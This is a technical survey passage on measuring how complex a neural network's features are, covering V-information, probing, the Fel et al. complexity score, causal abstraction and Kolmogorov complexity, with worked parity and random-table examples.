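# Measuring how complex a neural network's features are: V-information and its alternatives

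## Features, probes and the V-information score

The complexity of a feature is how hard it is to extract from an input or from the activations inside a neural network. Averaging the colour of a photograph's pixels is enough to tell whether it is mostly blue, but telling whether it shows an insect's legs is much harder. Trained networks tend to rely on features that are easy to compute, even when a harder one would be a better guide. For example, an image classifier may rely on the texture of an animal's coat rather than its shape, and then fail on a picture in which the two disagree. Predicting such shortcuts requires a way to tell easy features from hard ones, which is one reason researchers want to measure complexity.

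No single measure of feature complexity is generally accepted. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on V-information, a version of Shannon's mutual information in which the decoder has limited powers. This measure is a good place to start because it is close to what people who study networks already do and its gaps are easy to state exactly.

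### Representations, features and probes

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. The new list is the layer's representation of the input, and the numbers in it are called activations.

A feature is a number or label that depends on the input, such as how much sky a picture contains or the grammatical subject of a sentence. It need not match any single activation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out the usual picture, in which a network encodes features as directions in activation space and has more features than neurons, so the features overlap. This overlap is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers fit a dictionary, a large set of directions chosen so that a sum of only a few of them approximates each representation. The weight on a direction is then the value of that feature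 for that input. A common tool for fitting the dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network.

A decoder is any function that recovers a feature from an input or a representation. A probe is a decoder that a researcher trains on labelled examples while the network stays frozen. The standard choice is a linear probe, which computes *Wh* + *b* from a representation *h*. In one typical use, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a separate linear probe for each position in a short sequence of numbers, each reading only the encoder's final hidden state. The probes were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks and weaker at some positions on two more complex recurrent designs. For a yes-or-no feature, the usual linear probe is logistic, which means it converts the linear output into a probability between 0 and 1.

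A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can use, but not that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this as settled in the probing literature. The same limit applies to every score based on probes, which measures how available a feature is but not whether the feature affects the output.

### From mutual information to V-information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a feature *Y* that takes each value *y* with probability *p(y)*, it is

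$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The entropy *H(Y)* measures uncertainty about *Y*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy *H(Y|X)* is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces that uncertainty on average, *I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)*.

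Mutual information does not measure how hard a feature is to compute from the input, because its definition assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. If a feature *Y* is a fixed function of the input *X*, knowing *X* leaves no uncertainty about *Y*. The conditional entropy *H(Y|X)* is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals the entropy of *Y*, however hard the function is to compute.

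Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed that one assumption. They fix in advance a predictive family V, the set of decoders that one may use. A member *f* of the family takes either an input *x* or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the values of *Y*. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the value that turned out to be true. V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach, without the input or with it:

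$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

V-information, written *I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y)*, is the V-entropy without the input minus the V-entropy with it.

Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the best decoder in the family always gives the correct value a probability of 0.8. Its penalty is 0.32 bit. Without the input the penalty would be 1 bit, so the V-information is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bit.

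The family has to meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any distribution that a decoder in the family can output, the family must also contain a decoder that outputs that distribution regardless of the input. A linear probe meets the condition if it can set its weights to zero and keep its constant term. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent.

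If V contains every possible function, V-information is Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, V-information is the variance of *Y* times *R²*, the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Processing *X* cannot raise its mutual information with *Y* (the data processing inequality), but it can raise V-information, because it can perform some of the computation that the decoders in V are too weak to do. A network's layers may therefore make a feature increasingly available to a linear probe without adding any information in Shannon's sense. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of complexity should depend on a weak decoder.

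In practice, one must estimate V-information from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from *N* samples is close to the true value with high probability, provided that V is not too rich. For linear-Gaussian decoders of bounded size, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The guarantee is weaker for rich families. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used V-information to measure how much the text of Etsy product listings reveals about what an AI agent will decide about them, with a fine-tuned language model as the decoder. They point out that training such a model isn't guaranteed to find the best decoder in the family. If the decoder that has the input falls short of the best one, the estimate is too low. Linear regression avoids this problem because its optimum has an exact formula.

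### The layer-averaged score

Fel and colleagues turn V-information into a complexity score by computing it at every layer. Let *f<sub>ℓ</sub>(x)* be the representation of input *x* at layer *ℓ*, out of *n* layers, and let *z* be the feature. Then

$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big),$$

where V is the family of linear probes with Gaussian noise. A feature that a linear probe can recover from the first layer onwards has a high average and so a low *K*. If the feature becomes recoverable only near the end, *K* is high.

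The sentence after this formula in the paper describes *K* backwards. It says "A higher score implies that the feature z is readily accessible" and associates a lower score with features that emerge only at the end of the network, if at all. That is true of the average V-information, but *K* is one minus that average, so a higher *K* means a less accessible feature. Appendix C describes the score correctly, with 1 for a complex feature that is not available and 0 for a simple one that is fully available. Fel and colleagues left the sentence unchanged in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Anyone who codes the score from that paragraph alone may rank the features in reverse.

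Appendix C also settles how the score is normalised, which turns out to be rather loosely. With the noise variance set at one half, the V-information at each layer works out as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(f_\ell(x)\to z) = \mathrm{Var}(z)\cdot R^2_\ell ,$$

so the unit is the variance of the feature and not the bit. Its ceiling is Var(*z*), which need not be 1. Fel and colleagues note that *K* is therefore not strictly bounded, that they added the 1 "for the ease of plotting", and that in their data the values happened to fall between 0 and 1. They expect a variance of about 1 because the inputs are centred and scaled and the network's normalisation tends to preserve this. But that is an argument about activations, and *z* is a dictionary coefficient, whose scale is a matter of convention: double the coefficient, halve the direction it multiplies, and the reconstruction is the same. Under the formula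 as printed, a feature with a variance of 0.2 cannot score below 0.8 even if every layer gives it away completely.

Rescaling each feature to unit variance before scoring it fixes this problem. *K* is then one minus the average *R²* and stays between 0 and 1. The linear predictors in Appendix C have no constant term, so optional ignorance can fail and the V-information can go negative unless one is added or both the activations and the feature are centred. *R²* should also be measured on inputs that weren't used to fit the probe. With 2,048 activations and 20,000 images, least squares appears to explain about a tenth of the variance of pure noise on the images used for the fit.

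Even with these repairs, the average hides how *R²* changes across layers. Take a ten-layer network and a feature of unit variance. If *R²* is 0 for the first seven layers and 1 for the last three, *K* is 0.7. *K* is also 0.7 if *R²* is 0.3 at every layer, although the probe then partly recovers the feature from the first layer and never does better. Plotting the ten values before relying on their mean helps distinguish such cases.

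The score also assumes that each layer offers the best possible representation for a linear probe, as Fel and colleagues state. They want to know how much of the feature a computation of depth *ℓ* followed by a linear readout could extract, but they measure how much a linear probe extracts from this particular network's representation at layer *ℓ*. These quantities are equal only if the assumption holds. The argument for it is that a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by the end, so each layer plausibly moves in that direction. Where the assumption fails, the measured V-information is too low and *K* is too high. This happens, for instance, when the most efficient route to a feature first makes it harder to read out linearly and only later makes it easy.

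### What the score showed in a ResNet50

Fel and colleagues applied *K* to a ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. They trained it for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. The network reached 78.9% accuracy on the validation images. To extract features, they fitted a dictionary of 10,000 directions, ten for each class, to the activations of the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 channels. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative values in the directions or coefficients and so suits a layer whose activations are never negative. When they replaced the activations with their reconstruction from the dictionary, the network gave the same prediction more than 99% of the time, so the dictionary lost little that mattered for classification.

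Fel and colleagues then computed *K* for each of the 10,000 features on 20,000 validation images. To make inspection by eye manageable, they grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30, chosen to cover the range from simple to complex. The simplest features detected sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity included detectors for low-resolution images and trademarks, as well as many features related to people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. The most complex features detected ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Whiskers and insect legs are both thin filaments, which image models are known to have trouble tracing. The ordering is reassuring, but Fel and colleagues call this part of the work qualitative and exploratory. It cannot distinguish a good measure from a mediocre one, because almost any sensible score would rank sky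 as simpler than whiskers.

The next finding concerns where in the network the features come from. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell\big(f_\ell(x)\big).$$

The first term, the residual branch, passes the old representation on unchanged. The second, the main branch, is new computation. Fel and colleagues took the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features and measured how similar the activations on each branch were to the feature's final value. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of activations group the same images. For the simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards, so the network computes these features early and then passes them along. For the complex ones, both branches built up the feature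 gradually. A repeat with V-information, on a different ResNet50 and a different dictionary, gave the same trend on another scale. The finding was partly expected, since *K* is low precisely when early layers already contain the feature, but the experiment also shows the route by which the feature reaches the end of the network.

A feature's importance is distinct from its complexity and is easy to measure at the penultimate layer, where the network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features. Importance is the average absolute size of a feature's contribution to that sum. At the end of training, complex features tended to be less important, and simple ones dominated the decisions. This pattern was not present at the end of the first epoch. Accuracy still dropped noticeably when Fel and colleagues removed the complex features progressively, starting with the most complex. They call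 these support features because the network needs them to maintain its accuracy, even though each contributes little.

Among the top 1% of features by importance, average complexity fell during training. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers as the network finds shorter ways to compute them. This is the study's most striking claim, but also its least certain. The researchers concede that the assumption behind *K* clearly fails early in training, when some features could have a simpler representation than the one the network gives them, so *K* starts too high. Its fall could mean that the network found shorter computations, but it could equally mean that the layers came to represent the same features more linearly. The researchers also extracted the 10,000 features afresh at each epoch, so the curve does not follow a fixed set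 of features. They mention frequency as another possible explanation, since features that occur in more images count as more important on average. The finding that a trained ResNet50 relies on simple features is better supported than this account of how it came to do so.

All of these results come from one architecture and one training schedule, though *From Colors to Classes* (2025) gives some support for the general picture. It studied vision transformers, which lack convolutional networks' built-in progression from small image regions to large ones. Neurons in early layers responded mostly to colours and patterns, and those in late layers to objects and places. By an automatic rating, the images that most activated each neuron grew steadily more complex from layer to layer in every model except DINOv2, where the rating peaked in the middle, dipped slightly and rose again at the last layer.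 This agrees with the ResNet50 results but does not test *K*, because the rating measures the complexity of images rather than how well a probe can recover a feature.

### Four test features

Artificial features can show that a complexity measure is wrong, whereas natural images can't, because nobody knows the true complexity of a feature such as a whisker detector. This example uses an input of twenty independent fair bits and four features computed from them. The first feature is one of the bits. The second is the majority of three bits, which is 1 if at least two of them are 1. The third is the parity of ten bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The fourth looks up its value in a fixed table that has one row for each of the 1,024 settings of ten bits, with each row's value chosen by a coin toss.

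Each feature is a fixed function of the input and equals 1 about half the time, so each shares about 1 bit of mutual information with the input. Linear probes on the raw bits give different results. The table below shows the V-information for logistic probes and *R²* for the least-squares probes on which *K* is based.

| Test feature | Mutual information | V-information, logistic probe | *R²*, least-squares probe |
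|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.75 |
| Parity of ten bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Random table on ten bits | about 1 bit | about 0.01 bit | about 0.01 |

A logistic probe computes the majority correctly by adding the three bits and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. Scaling up its weights makes its predictions more confident, so its penalty approaches zero. A least-squares probe has no such threshold. Each bit has a correlation of 1/2 with the majority, and the squared correlations add up to 3/4, so the probe leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Majority therefore appears exactly as easy as a single bit when measured with a logistic probe, but harder when measured with a least-squares probe, even though both probes are linear.

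For the parity of ten bits, the V-information available to a logistic probe is exactly zero. Flipping any one bit flips the parity, so no single bit is correlated with it. The gradient of the logistic loss is therefore zero when all the weights are zero. Because the loss is convex in the weights, this point is a minimum, so the probe can do no better than ignore the input.

The random table scores slightly above zero by chance. With 1,024 coin tosses, each of the ten bits has a correlation of about 1/32 with the answer. A correlation *ρ* of that size adds about *ρ*²/(2 ln 2) bits, so the ten together add about 0.007 bit, which rounds to 0.01. The exact figure depends on the tosses.

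So parity and the random table look practically the same, even though parity is much simpler. Its rule fits in one sentence, and nine two-bit operations compute it. The random table has no rule, so communicating it generally requires sending all 1,024 entries.

Adding layers does not fix this. Suppose a network computes parity in stages, first for pairs of bits and then for larger groups, until only the parities of two halves are left. Neither parity is correlated with the final answer, and neither is any weighted sum of the two. *R²* is still zero when only one operation remains, so the earlier stages do not lower *K* at all.

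A richer family of decoders does not help by itself either. If the family contains every function of ten bits, parity and the table both get the full 1 bit, so the score again fails to distinguish them. With logistic probes plus the parity function, parity gets 1 bit and the table about 0.01, but choosing that family requires already knowing that the feature is parity.

V-information measures how well the best permitted decoder does, but not how many examples it takes to find that decoder, how long its description is, or how many steps it needs to run. A rival measure would have to account for these resources. Parity and the random table, for example, differ enormously in the length of their shortest description, and a single bit and a majority differ slightly in the number of operations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses a related problem with epiplexity, the amount of structure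 that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as distinct from what remains unpredictable to that observer. However, epiplexity describes a body of data, and ranking a network's features requires a figure for each feature.

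## Deciding whether to limit what the decoder can compute

The researcher must choose which decoders V-information allows. Allowing all of them gives Shannon's mutual information and avoids having to defend a particular family, but the layer-averaged score *K* could then not distinguish between features. Later layers depend only on earlier ones, so each feature *z* is a fixed function of the representation at every layer, and an unlimited decoder could recover it exactly from the first layer onwards. With *z* at unit variance, *K* would be 0 for every feature, including sky and whiskers.

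A measure of complexity therefore has to limit something, but researchers disagree about whether to limit the decoder's computation and whether anyone can justify choosing one limit over another.

### Recoding, encryption and pseudorandom bits

Every layer is a function of the input, so by the data processing inequality the raw input has at least as much mutual information with a feature as any layer does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that for BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into one vector per word, the two are exactly equal. They assume that no two words in context ever receive the same vector, and they ignore rounding. BERT then has an inverse, and for a sentence *S* and a linguistic label *T*,

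$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)\ =\ I(T;S).$$

The argument holds for any network that maps different inputs to different representations, including one with random weights, so it does not depend on what BERT learned in training.

Mutual information doesn't measure how easily a probe can read a feature. Suppose the parity feature uses the first ten of the twenty bits, and the single-bit feature is the tenth. We then recode the input by replacing the tenth bit with the parity of all ten. This loses no information, because the old tenth bit is the parity of the ten new bits. A linear probe now reads the parity perfectly and gets nothing about the old tenth bit, whereas before the recoding it did the reverse. Both features have 1 bit of mutual information with the input before and after.

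Encryption is a recoding that is much harder to undo. A cipher with a fixed key turns different images into different scrambled images, so each scrambled image carries the same information about insect legs as the original. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Given unlimited time, anyone could use the public key to recover the message, so the plain and encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about the label.

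This example depends on the choice of V. Once the key is fixed, a decryption routine with the private key written into it is a fast program. If V contained every fast program, it would contain that routine, and encryption would barely reduce V-information, because V-information doesn't account for how hard the routine is to find.

A pseudorandom generator avoids this difficulty. It is a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, which no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose each example has a fresh 128-bit random seed, *X* is the first thousand bits of output, and *Y* is the next bit. In practice a thousand bits are enough to identify the seed, so *X* determines *Y* and the mutual information is about 1 bit. Yet fast predictors can do almost no better than guess, and hard-coding a seed doesn't help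 because each example uses a new one. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. Epiplexity starts from the same gap between what the data determine and what an observer can compute.

Xu and colleagues point out a related asymmetry in V-information. A one-way function *h* is easy to compute and hard to invert, so if V contains all polynomial-time functions, *x* has far more V-information about *h(x)* than *h(x)* has about *x*. Mutual information is the same in both directions, which is a serious defect in a measure of difficulty.

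### When any network matches any algorithm

Unlimited maps also cause trouble for methods that intervene on a representation rather than just read it. To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, causal abstraction changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching part of the network, then checks whether their outputs still agree. To find the matching part, the researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to the algorithm's variable. The test replaces the assigned coordinates with their values from a run on a different input, maps everything back to activations, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

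Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
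- The network has enough room for its layers and neurons to follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual runs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory, because some architectures cannot produce every output. They also describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting, because it relies on complete information about the network and its hidden states. So the proof doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

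Their experiments suggest that one often can. In the first task, a network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. A three-layer network solved it with more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithms, which first compute one or both equalities, dropped substantially at the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the results no longer suggested where the network keeps the variable. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

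The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment from the start of training, whereas alignment with linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. These results go further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

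On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names absent from training, because the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the network.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) answer Sutter and colleagues with a general argument about what makes an explanation good. They accept the theorem and agree that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control it, but they deny that every implementation explains anything. They argue that an explanation should help predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and that a contrived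 map is unlikely to do so. They therefore choose which maps to allow based on the purpose of the explanation, and expect the choice to differ between kinds of system and task. They also write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but this is true only for the copying algorithm, since the other maps were learnable.

Generalisation to new inputs is also a good test of a decoder, but it does not replace a limit on computation. A large enough decoder could decode the parity of ten bits from the raw input and generalise perfectly, because it could learn to compute the parity entirely by itself.

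### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view. If the question is how much a representation reveals about a label, they argue, the answer is the mutual information, and a researcher should use whichever probe estimates it best. Suppose a probe *q* assigns probabilities to the label *T* given the representation *R*. Its average penalty is

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T\mid R) + \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big],$$

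where the KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So *H(T) − H<sub>q</sub>(T|R)* can only underestimate the mutual information, and a better probe brings the estimate closer. On this view there is no difference between a probe that finds a linguistic property in the representation and one that learns the task, which removes the reason to prefer a simple probe.

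They applied this to part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data. Their baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by less than 9% of the tags' entropy. In Turkish, a probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText left only 0.23. For labels of the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%.

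The Turkish result cannot be a correct estimate of mutual information. One can recover the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector, so the data processing inequality guarantees that BERT has at least as much information as fastText. As Pimentel and colleagues recognise, the figure is negative because the probes did not learn well enough from limited training data. The experiment was meant to measure information, but the comparison depended on how easily a probe could learn from each representation.

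Pimentel and colleagues concede much of this themselves. They note that perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the representation, and they call on future work to define ease of extraction rigorously. Their objection is to the crude definitions then in use. Counting a probe's layers, for instance, isn't enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough. (They write that it can "represent any function", which is stronger than the theorem they cite.)

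The test features support them. A single hidden layer with ten threshold units can compute the parity of ten bits. Unit *k* switches on when at least *k* bits are 1, and the output adds the units with alternating signs. A single hidden layer can also compute the random table with about 512 units, one for each row that holds a 1. The two probes are equally complex if we count only layers. This is a strong argument against limiting depth alone, but not against limiting depth and width together.

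### Dependence on the family, and what Kolmogorov complexity offers instead

Another objection is that, however carefully V is chosen, the score depends on V as much as on the feature. Some choice of V can make any given feature look easiest. For example, if V contains only constant predictions and the parity of ten bits, the parity scores 1 bit and any individual bit scores 0, which reverses the ranking from a logistic probe.

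Kolmogorov complexity seems to escape this problem. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object *x* on a universal machine *U*, meaning a machine that can imitate any other. Write it *C<sub>U</sub>(x)*, to keep it apart from the score *K*. For two universal machines *U* and *W* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

$$|C_U(x) - C_W(x)| \le c.$$

This is because any program for *W* also runs on *U* with an interpreter for *W* in front of it. The interpreter adds a fixed length that does not depend on *x*. V-information has no comparable guarantee. Switching from one family to another can change a feature's score from zero to its full entropy.

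For small objects, though, the constant can be too large to ignore. A feature on ten bits can be written as a table of 1,024 values, and a program that contains the table and prints it is barely longer than 1,024 bits. An interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, so the constant can exceed every difference in complexity between such features. One can even build a universal machine that prints the random table when its program is the single digit 0, and that runs whatever follows a leading 1 as an ordinary machine would. On that machine, the random table has complexity 1, which is lower than the complexity of parity.

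Some of the ranking still holds if we choose the machine before tossing the coins. Fewer than 2<sup>1014</sup> programs are shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand 1,024-bit tables has complexity below 1,014. Parity has a short program in any ordinary programming language, though no theorem guarantees one on the chosen machine. The constant matters less for objects much larger than the interpreter. A second difficulty remains at every size, which is that no algorithm computes *C*, because no general method can tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print *x*.

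Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long the program takes. Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time *t*:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\big(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\big),$$

where |*p*| is the length of a program *p* that prints *x* in *t(p)* steps. Doubling the running time costs the same as adding one bit to the program. This makes the quantity computable in principle. Printing *x* from a stored copy sets an upper limit on *Kt(x)*, so one only has to try programs up to a certain length and for a certain time. The search is still hopelessly slow for most purposes, and the constant from changing machines remains, with an additional term if one machine is slower.

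The time term makes almost no difference for the test features. Filling in the parity table takes about 9,000 operations, which adds 13 bits, and printing the random table takes about 1,000 steps, which adds 10. The term matters for short programs that run for an enormous time, since 2<sup>1000</sup> steps add 1,000 bits. It does not deal with pseudorandomness, because it counts the time to run the program but not the time an observer would need to find it. For example, a program of a few thousand bits might generate a million pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed in a billion steps. Those steps add only 30 bits, so the string is very simple by Levin's measure, although no fast observer would find any pattern in it.

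V-information does not account for how long a decoder takes to run. The family V only restricts which functions the decoder can use. Even when the family is defined by running time, as in Xu and colleagues' example of polynomial-time functions, slow and fast decoders within it count the same. If the input has a fixed size, such as twenty bits, a polynomial-time limit excludes no functions, because a lookup table can compute any function of that input in a bounded number of steps.

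### Limiting data instead of computation

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the training data. They regard the practice of studying only linearly encoded information as one that "seems arbitrary", and prefer to ask how much an observer could extract after *N* labelled examples. The observer is a Bayesian agent, with a prior over possible relations between representation and label that it updates on the examples *d<sub>N</sub>*. Bayesian mutual information is

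$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N) = H_\theta(T\mid d_N) - H_\theta(T\mid R, d_N),$$

where each *H<sub>θ</sub>* is the agent's average penalty when the labels follow their true distribution.

Bayesian information can be negative. Suppose an agent predicts one of two independent fair coins and, before seeing any data, believes they match with probability 2/3. Its penalty is 1 bit if it can't see the other coin and averages 1.085 bits if it can, so the other coin has −0.085 bit of Bayesian information. Processing a representation can also make it more informative, which violates the data processing inequality. Under some technical conditions, as *N* grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and V-information if they don't.

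Pimentel and Cotterell computed curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish as the data grew from a single example to each language's whole treebank. In English, information about parts of speech was easier to extract from the language model ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. Random word vectors did badly with little data but slowly approached fastText, as expected, because both identify the word. With very little data on English grammatical relations, the probe overfitted the many dimensions of BERT and its relatives, so their information was negative, while fastText's was positive. A single V-information value would not show how these results vary with the amount of data.

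But limiting data still leaves an arbitrary choice, because the result now depends on the agent's prior much as it depended on V. For the parity feature, an agent that gives equal weight to each possible parity of the twenty bits usually identifies the right one after a little more than twenty random examples. An agent that gives equal weight to every possible truth table on twenty bits learns only the rows it has seen, so it needs about 727,000 random examples to reach half a bit of information.

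The encryption argument also applies here. Suppose the feature is the first bit of an image's encryption under an unknown 128-bit key, and the agent's prior gives every key equal probability. Each label rules out about half of the remaining keys, so somewhat more than 128 examples are enough to identify the key if the agent can check all 2<sup>128</sup> keys. This feature would therefore count as easy under a measure that limited only the data. In their experiments, Pimentel and Cotterell replaced the full Bayesian update with a single setting of a small network's weights, found by gradient descent, which also limited computation. This suggests that a limit on examples supplements a limit on computation rather than replacing it.

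### Reporting results for nested families

If no single family is right, one can report the score for a series of families, each containing the one before. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises the V-entropy, whether or not the decoder sees the input. V-information is the V-entropy without the input minus the V-entropy with it, so it could still fall if the first dropped by more than the second. For a yes-or-no feature, this can't happen as long as every family includes all constant predictions.

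Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give an example of such a report for a related problem, the similarity of two representations. They measured how well one representation reconstructs the other, using three nested families of linear maps: rotations and reflections, the same with a change of scale, and unrestricted linear maps with a constant term. They tested 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, and in every pair similarity rose as the family grew. Nesting guarantees this order if the fitting works, so the useful result is the size of the gaps. Some representations looked distant under rotations and reflections but nearly identical under unrestricted linear maps. They conclude that researchers must choose V explicitly, and they regard this as a design freedom rather than a weakness.

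We learn more about the test features from nested decoder families than from any single family. For a least-squares probe given every product of up to *d* of the twenty input bits, *R²* with unlimited data is as follows.

| Largest product *d* | One bit | Majority of three bits | Parity of ten bits | Random table on ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | about 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | about 0.05 |
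| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 0.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 0.62 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Parity and the random table were almost indistinguishable with a linear probe, but their curves are very different. Parity looks harder than the random table until the last step. If the series instead increased the number of two-bit operations a decoder could use, nine would be enough to compute parity, while a typical random table would need many more. A series of families therefore gives a fuller description, but the researcher still has to choose how the families grow.

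The larger families also take a lot of computation to fit. At *d* = 10, the probe has 616,666 coefficients for an input of only twenty bits. A short series of families chosen for a clear reason is probably more useful than a long one.

Sutter and colleagues trained such a series of maps on Pythia. The number of layers the map needed fell over the course of Pythia's training, and that trend is more informative than the accuracy of either the simplest or the most powerful map.

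### Matching the decoder to the next layer

The best reason to choose one decoder family over another may come from the network itself. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that an internal state contains from information in a format that later stages can use. For example, the retina's output contains the identity of an object, but only further processing makes it linearly decodable. They describe linear decoding as an explicit assumption about which formats are usable. If the purpose of limiting the decoder is to measure usable information, V should contain the functions that the next layer could compute from the representation.

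Linear probes have some justification because most layers begin with a weighted sum of their inputs. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for whether a later system can easily read something out. They also report that no one has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have them. A linear probe would give features with nonlinear representations too low a score.

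Once a network has computed the parities *p* and *q* of the two halves, a linear probe still explains none of the variance in the final answer. But many layers follow their weighted sum with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the answer, because ReLU(*p* − *q*) + ReLU(*q* − *p*) is 1 exactly when *p* and *q* differ. A probe with a single layer of these two units and a linear readout therefore has an *R²* of 1, but it still can't compute the answer from the partial parities in earlier layers.

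Matching the probe to the next layer has drawbacks. Each block in a ResNet50 contains three convolutions, so matching the probe to the next layer gives a different family V than matching it to the next block. The residual branch also passes representations on, so a feature may be used by a much later layer rather than the next one. If V depends on the architecture, scores from two different networks are no longer directly comparable. Finally, a matched probe measures what the next layer could extract with suitable weights. Baker and colleagues treat what the layer extracts with its actual weights as a separate question.

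This is still the most defensible choice of V for finding out what one network can easily extract from its own representations. It should be reported alongside the linear score, because a probe with a hidden layer has more weights and a non-convex loss, so its result depends more heavily on the number of labelled examples and on how well training goes.

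## Measuring probe accuracy at a fixed budget

V-information ignores how many labelled examples a probe needs, but that number is a sign of how hard a feature is to extract. The simplest way to use it is to give every feature the same budget. The researcher chooses a type of probe and a training method, fixes the number of labelled examples or the size of the probe, trains the probe on the network's representations, and reports its accuracy on held-out inputs. A feature that the probe predicts with 95% accuracy then counts as less complex than one it predicts with 60% accuracy.

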